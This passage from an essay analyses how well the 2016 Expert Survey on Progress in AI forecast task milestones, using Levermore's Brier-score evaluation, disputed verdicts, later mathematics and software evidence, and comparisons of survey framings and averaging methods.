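where oᵢ is 1 if the task was feasible and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't help. A forecaster who believes 30% expects a score of 0.3 · (1 − p)² + 0.7 · p², which is lowest when she answers p = 30%.

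One task in the 2016 survey was to write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm, from a specification and examples. The median answers were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. To score this forecast after 5.5 years, we need a probability for that date. No respondent gave one, so we have to assume a curve. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 5.7 passes within four percentage points of all three medians and gives 25% at 5.5 years. The score is then (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56 if the task was feasible by that date and 0.25² = 0.06 if it wasn't.

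### The 2016 tasks, scored in 2023

Levermore (2023), of Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 tasks from the 2016 round as of February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a well-funded lab could get AI to do it within a year, so he allowed a year for that work and tested the forecasts of what would be feasible 5.5 years after the survey. He scored a task as achieved only if someone had publicly shown an AI system doing it.

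He judged that AI had achieved ten tasks: grouping unfamiliar objects, making a video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, sorting long lists, writing simple Python, answering three kinds of factual question, explaining moves in games and winning at poker.

He rounded the probabilities instead of fitting curves. Each task got the highest of 10%, 50% or 90% that the median answers had reached by 5.5 years, or 10% if they had reached none of these. The Python task therefore got 10% instead of 25%, and scored 0.81. The average score over all 32 tasks was 0.21.

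Rounding down made almost no difference to the score, though Levermore thought it was unfair to the respondents. Joining the median answers with straight lines instead, starting from zero, gives an average score of 0.22. Rounding down worsens the score for tasks that were achieved and improves it for those that weren't, and here the two effects nearly cancel.

The respondents got the overall pace about right. The straight-line probabilities add up to 9.2 tasks, and ten were achieved. But this is a weak test, because the count would have a standard deviation of about two if the tasks were independent.

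The respondents did less well at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody knew that percentage in advance. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The respondents therefore beat random ordering, but the correlation between their probabilities and the outcomes is only about 0.24, which could easily be luck with 32 tasks.

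Levermore also tested whether earlier or later dates would have done better. The last column repeats his test with straight lines, counting anything past the 90% point as 90%.

| Forecast dates | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

He took this as slight evidence for the respondents' dates over dates 1.5 times earlier or later. But applying his rounding rule to his published table gives only 0.24 and 0.25 for the shifted dates. In the last column, each difference from the original score is smaller than its standard error. The data are consistent with forecasts that were well timed, somewhat too early or somewhat too late.

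Scores from other forecasters are hard to compare with these unless both groups answered the same questions, because a Brier score depends on how difficult the questions are. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that the site's forecasts beat naive baselines. It also disputes a published Brier score of 0.237 for those forecasts, which came from a small subset of the questions.

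### Disagreements over the verdicts

Readers of the forum version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, challenged several of Levermore's verdicts, and he changed two. He had counted StarCraft as achieved, but changed this because the task requires beating the very best human players, and DeepMind's system had beaten only 99.8% of players. He also changed explaining game moves from not achieved to achieved, after a commenter pointed to ChatGPT's explanations of its chess moves and he tried Scrabble with it himself.

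The second change alone raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft change had no effect, because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Four other disputes remained:

- **Python.** Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models shouldn't count, because they have seen sorting algorithms in training and the task allows only a specification and examples. Levermore took that limit to apply after training.
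- **Transcription.** The task requires a system to match a typical person in a noisy place with varied accents. Levermore thought that OpenAI's Whisper did, but a commenter who tried it on such a recording thought it did worse.
- **Translation.** One commenter counted this as achieved after a few tests of ChatGPT. Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated better.
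- **School essays.** Levermore cited a teacher who gave two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. He later agreed that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot passed, but it came out too late for his deadline.

Each of these verdicts changes the score by 0.025. If none of the four tasks counts as achieved, the score is 0.16, and if all four do, it is 0.26, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The published 0.21 therefore depends heavily on how one person read the task descriptions.

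Counting only public demonstrations makes forecasts look too early, because the survey asked what labs could do, while the public record contains only what they did. The median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds within six years. Levermore marked this as not achieved, but suspected that no lab had seriously tried. He guessed that if labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of four neglected tasks, including this one and folding laundry.

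The 2022 answers raise the opposite concern. One commenter complained that respondents had forecast about five years for several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and for at least one that AI could already do. After a quick look at the data, Levermore agreed that many tasks he had marked as achieved still had forecast dates in the future. The commenter concluded that the 2016 respondents had probably been lucky. But the 2022 respondents may have read the task descriptions more strictly than the people who judged whether the tasks had been achieved. Asking respondents first whether each task is feasible today could separate these explanations.

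### The early tasks resolve first

Of the ten tasks that Levermore judged achieved, six had a 50% year of 2026, so they arrived at least three years early. Four other tasks had passed their 50% year without a demonstration: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. Looking only at the six early tasks would therefore make researchers seem far too cautious. An average error in years has to leave out the four late tasks, because nobody knows how late they will be.

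Scoring only the tasks that have already become feasible favours respondents who give early dates. Suppose five tasks become feasible after 5 years and five after 30. One respondent answers 5 years for all ten tasks, and another answers 30. After ten years, only the five early tasks can be scored, so the first respondent looks perfect and the second looks 25 years too late on every one. After 30 years, all ten can be scored, and each respondent was exactly right on five tasks and 25 years off on the other five.

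Levermore avoided this problem by scoring every task at the same date, whether or not it had been achieved. The drawback is that his score mostly tests the early part of each forecast, because the median respondent's 50% point was still in the future for 24 of the 32 tasks.

### Four tasks with later evidence

More evidence was available by October 2026. Grace and colleagues show the 2023 dates for single tasks only in charts, but their text gives enough detail to narrow some of them down. Respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming automatable within ten years. One exception was proving publishable theorems, which they expected AI to do about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. The chart places this shortly before HLMI, which implies a date in the mid-2040s.

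| Task | Median 50% year, 2016 | Combined 50% year, 2023 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | By 2033 | Levermore judged it achieved by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | By 2033 | Silver-medal standard at another contest in 2024, and research-level proofs in 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Mid-2040s | A large collection of AI-written manuscripts in October 2026 |
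| Build a payment-processing website | Not asked | By 2028 | Software tasks of about three hours at 80% success in May 2026 |

The forecast for theorems looks furthest off. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with a collection of manuscripts (cited in Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The Next Web reports OpenAI's warning that results without computer-checked proofs may contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

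The task description requires a system that works routinely and autonomously, chooses the theorems itself, and produces results that top journals would publish. Hundreds of manuscripts are good evidence of routine output, but they don't show how much people guided the work. A computer can check that a proof is correct, but not whether a top journal would want the theorem. Still, if referees accept even a modest share of these papers and the model needed little help, the task became feasible about two decades before the date forecast in 2023. In the fixed-probabilities framing, that forecast had hardly moved since 2022.

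Grace and colleagues mention a result closely related to the Putnam forecasts. In July 2024, nine months after their survey, DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A silver medal doesn't meet the Putnam standard, but a system that can prove new research results probably does. The 2016 forecast of 2051 was almost certainly much too late, and the 2023 forecast probably was too, unless its 50% year fell well before 2033.

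The payment website is harder to judge. The system must build the whole site, including secure payments, from a set of specifications without further human input. The benchmark result in the table comes from other software tasks, so it makes the 2028 date plausible but doesn't confirm it. A fair test would need an agreed specification, a run without human help and an independent security check.

These four tasks can't show that researchers are too cautious in general, because all four involve mathematics or software. Levermore found that by 2023 AI had advanced faster than respondents expected in coding and text but more slowly in robotics and games, so a list of robotics tasks might make researchers look too optimistic.

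### The expert panel and benchmarks

Publishing benchmark scores prevents most disputes about whether a forecast of them came true. In its spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of the year.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
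| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

The record doubled during the survey, from 1.5 to 3.1 hours, and passed the public's forecast. That increase was 84% of the rise that the median expert expected by December. The record would have to grow by only about 18 more minutes over the rest of the year to match the median expert's forecast.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes more broadly, from recent benchmark results, that the institute's median expert substantially underestimates progress. This may not apply to ESPAI's tasks, because labs compete on prominent benchmarks but hardly anyone was working on a task like winning at Angry Birds.

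Experts also disagree enough that some must score badly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the panel in 2025 gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30% or less. If AI solves one by then, a forecast of 81% will score 0.04 and a forecast of 30% will score 0.49. If it doesn't, they will score 0.66 and 0.09.

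### Which framing and which average did better?

Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers. The earliest year in the fixed-years framing was ten years after the survey, so those answers couldn't be scored until 2026. They can now be scored without fitting a curve.

Fifteen of the 32 tasks allow an especially direct comparison of the two framings, because the fixed-probabilities group's median answer for a 50% chance was exactly ten years, and the fixed-years group gave probabilities for the same date. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, for example, the fixed-years group's median was 27.5%, compared with 50%. The effect of framing is less consistent for tasks than for HLMI. When Levermore compared ten tasks, the fixed-years framing gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

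Two forecasts for the same group of tasks score equally well when the share achieved is halfway between them. If the fixed-years probability had been 27.5% for all fifteen tasks, the fixed-probabilities framing would score better once more than 39% of the tasks were feasible. Levermore had already marked six of the fifteen, or 40%, as achieved by February 2023. This favours the fixed-probabilities framing only slightly, because the actual fixed-years answers vary and two of the six verdicts are disputed.

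Even if one framing produced clearly more accurate forecasts, that wouldn't prove it brings out people's beliefs more accurately. Any wording that leads to earlier dates will score better when progress is fast and worse when it is slow. A convincing test would need to cover fields where AI advanced quickly and fields where it didn't.

Mean and median aggregation are even harder to tell apart, because they usually agree near the 50% point and differ mainly at the ends of the curve. In the earlier example with three respondents, the mean probability at year 6 was 19% and the median was 12%. If forecasts like these covered many tasks and a quarter of the tasks were achieved, the mean would score 0.191 and the median 0.204. That difference would reach two standard errors only with about 80 independent tasks, and ESPAI has 39, many of them closely related.

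The most useful next step would be to score the individual 2016 answers as of summer 2026, using both framings and both averages. Several judges who haven't seen the forecasts should decide which tasks were feasible, and publish their disagreements. The ten-year answers from the 2022 and 2023 rounds can't be scored until 2032 and 2033, so there is time to agree on a test for each task before anyone knows the result.
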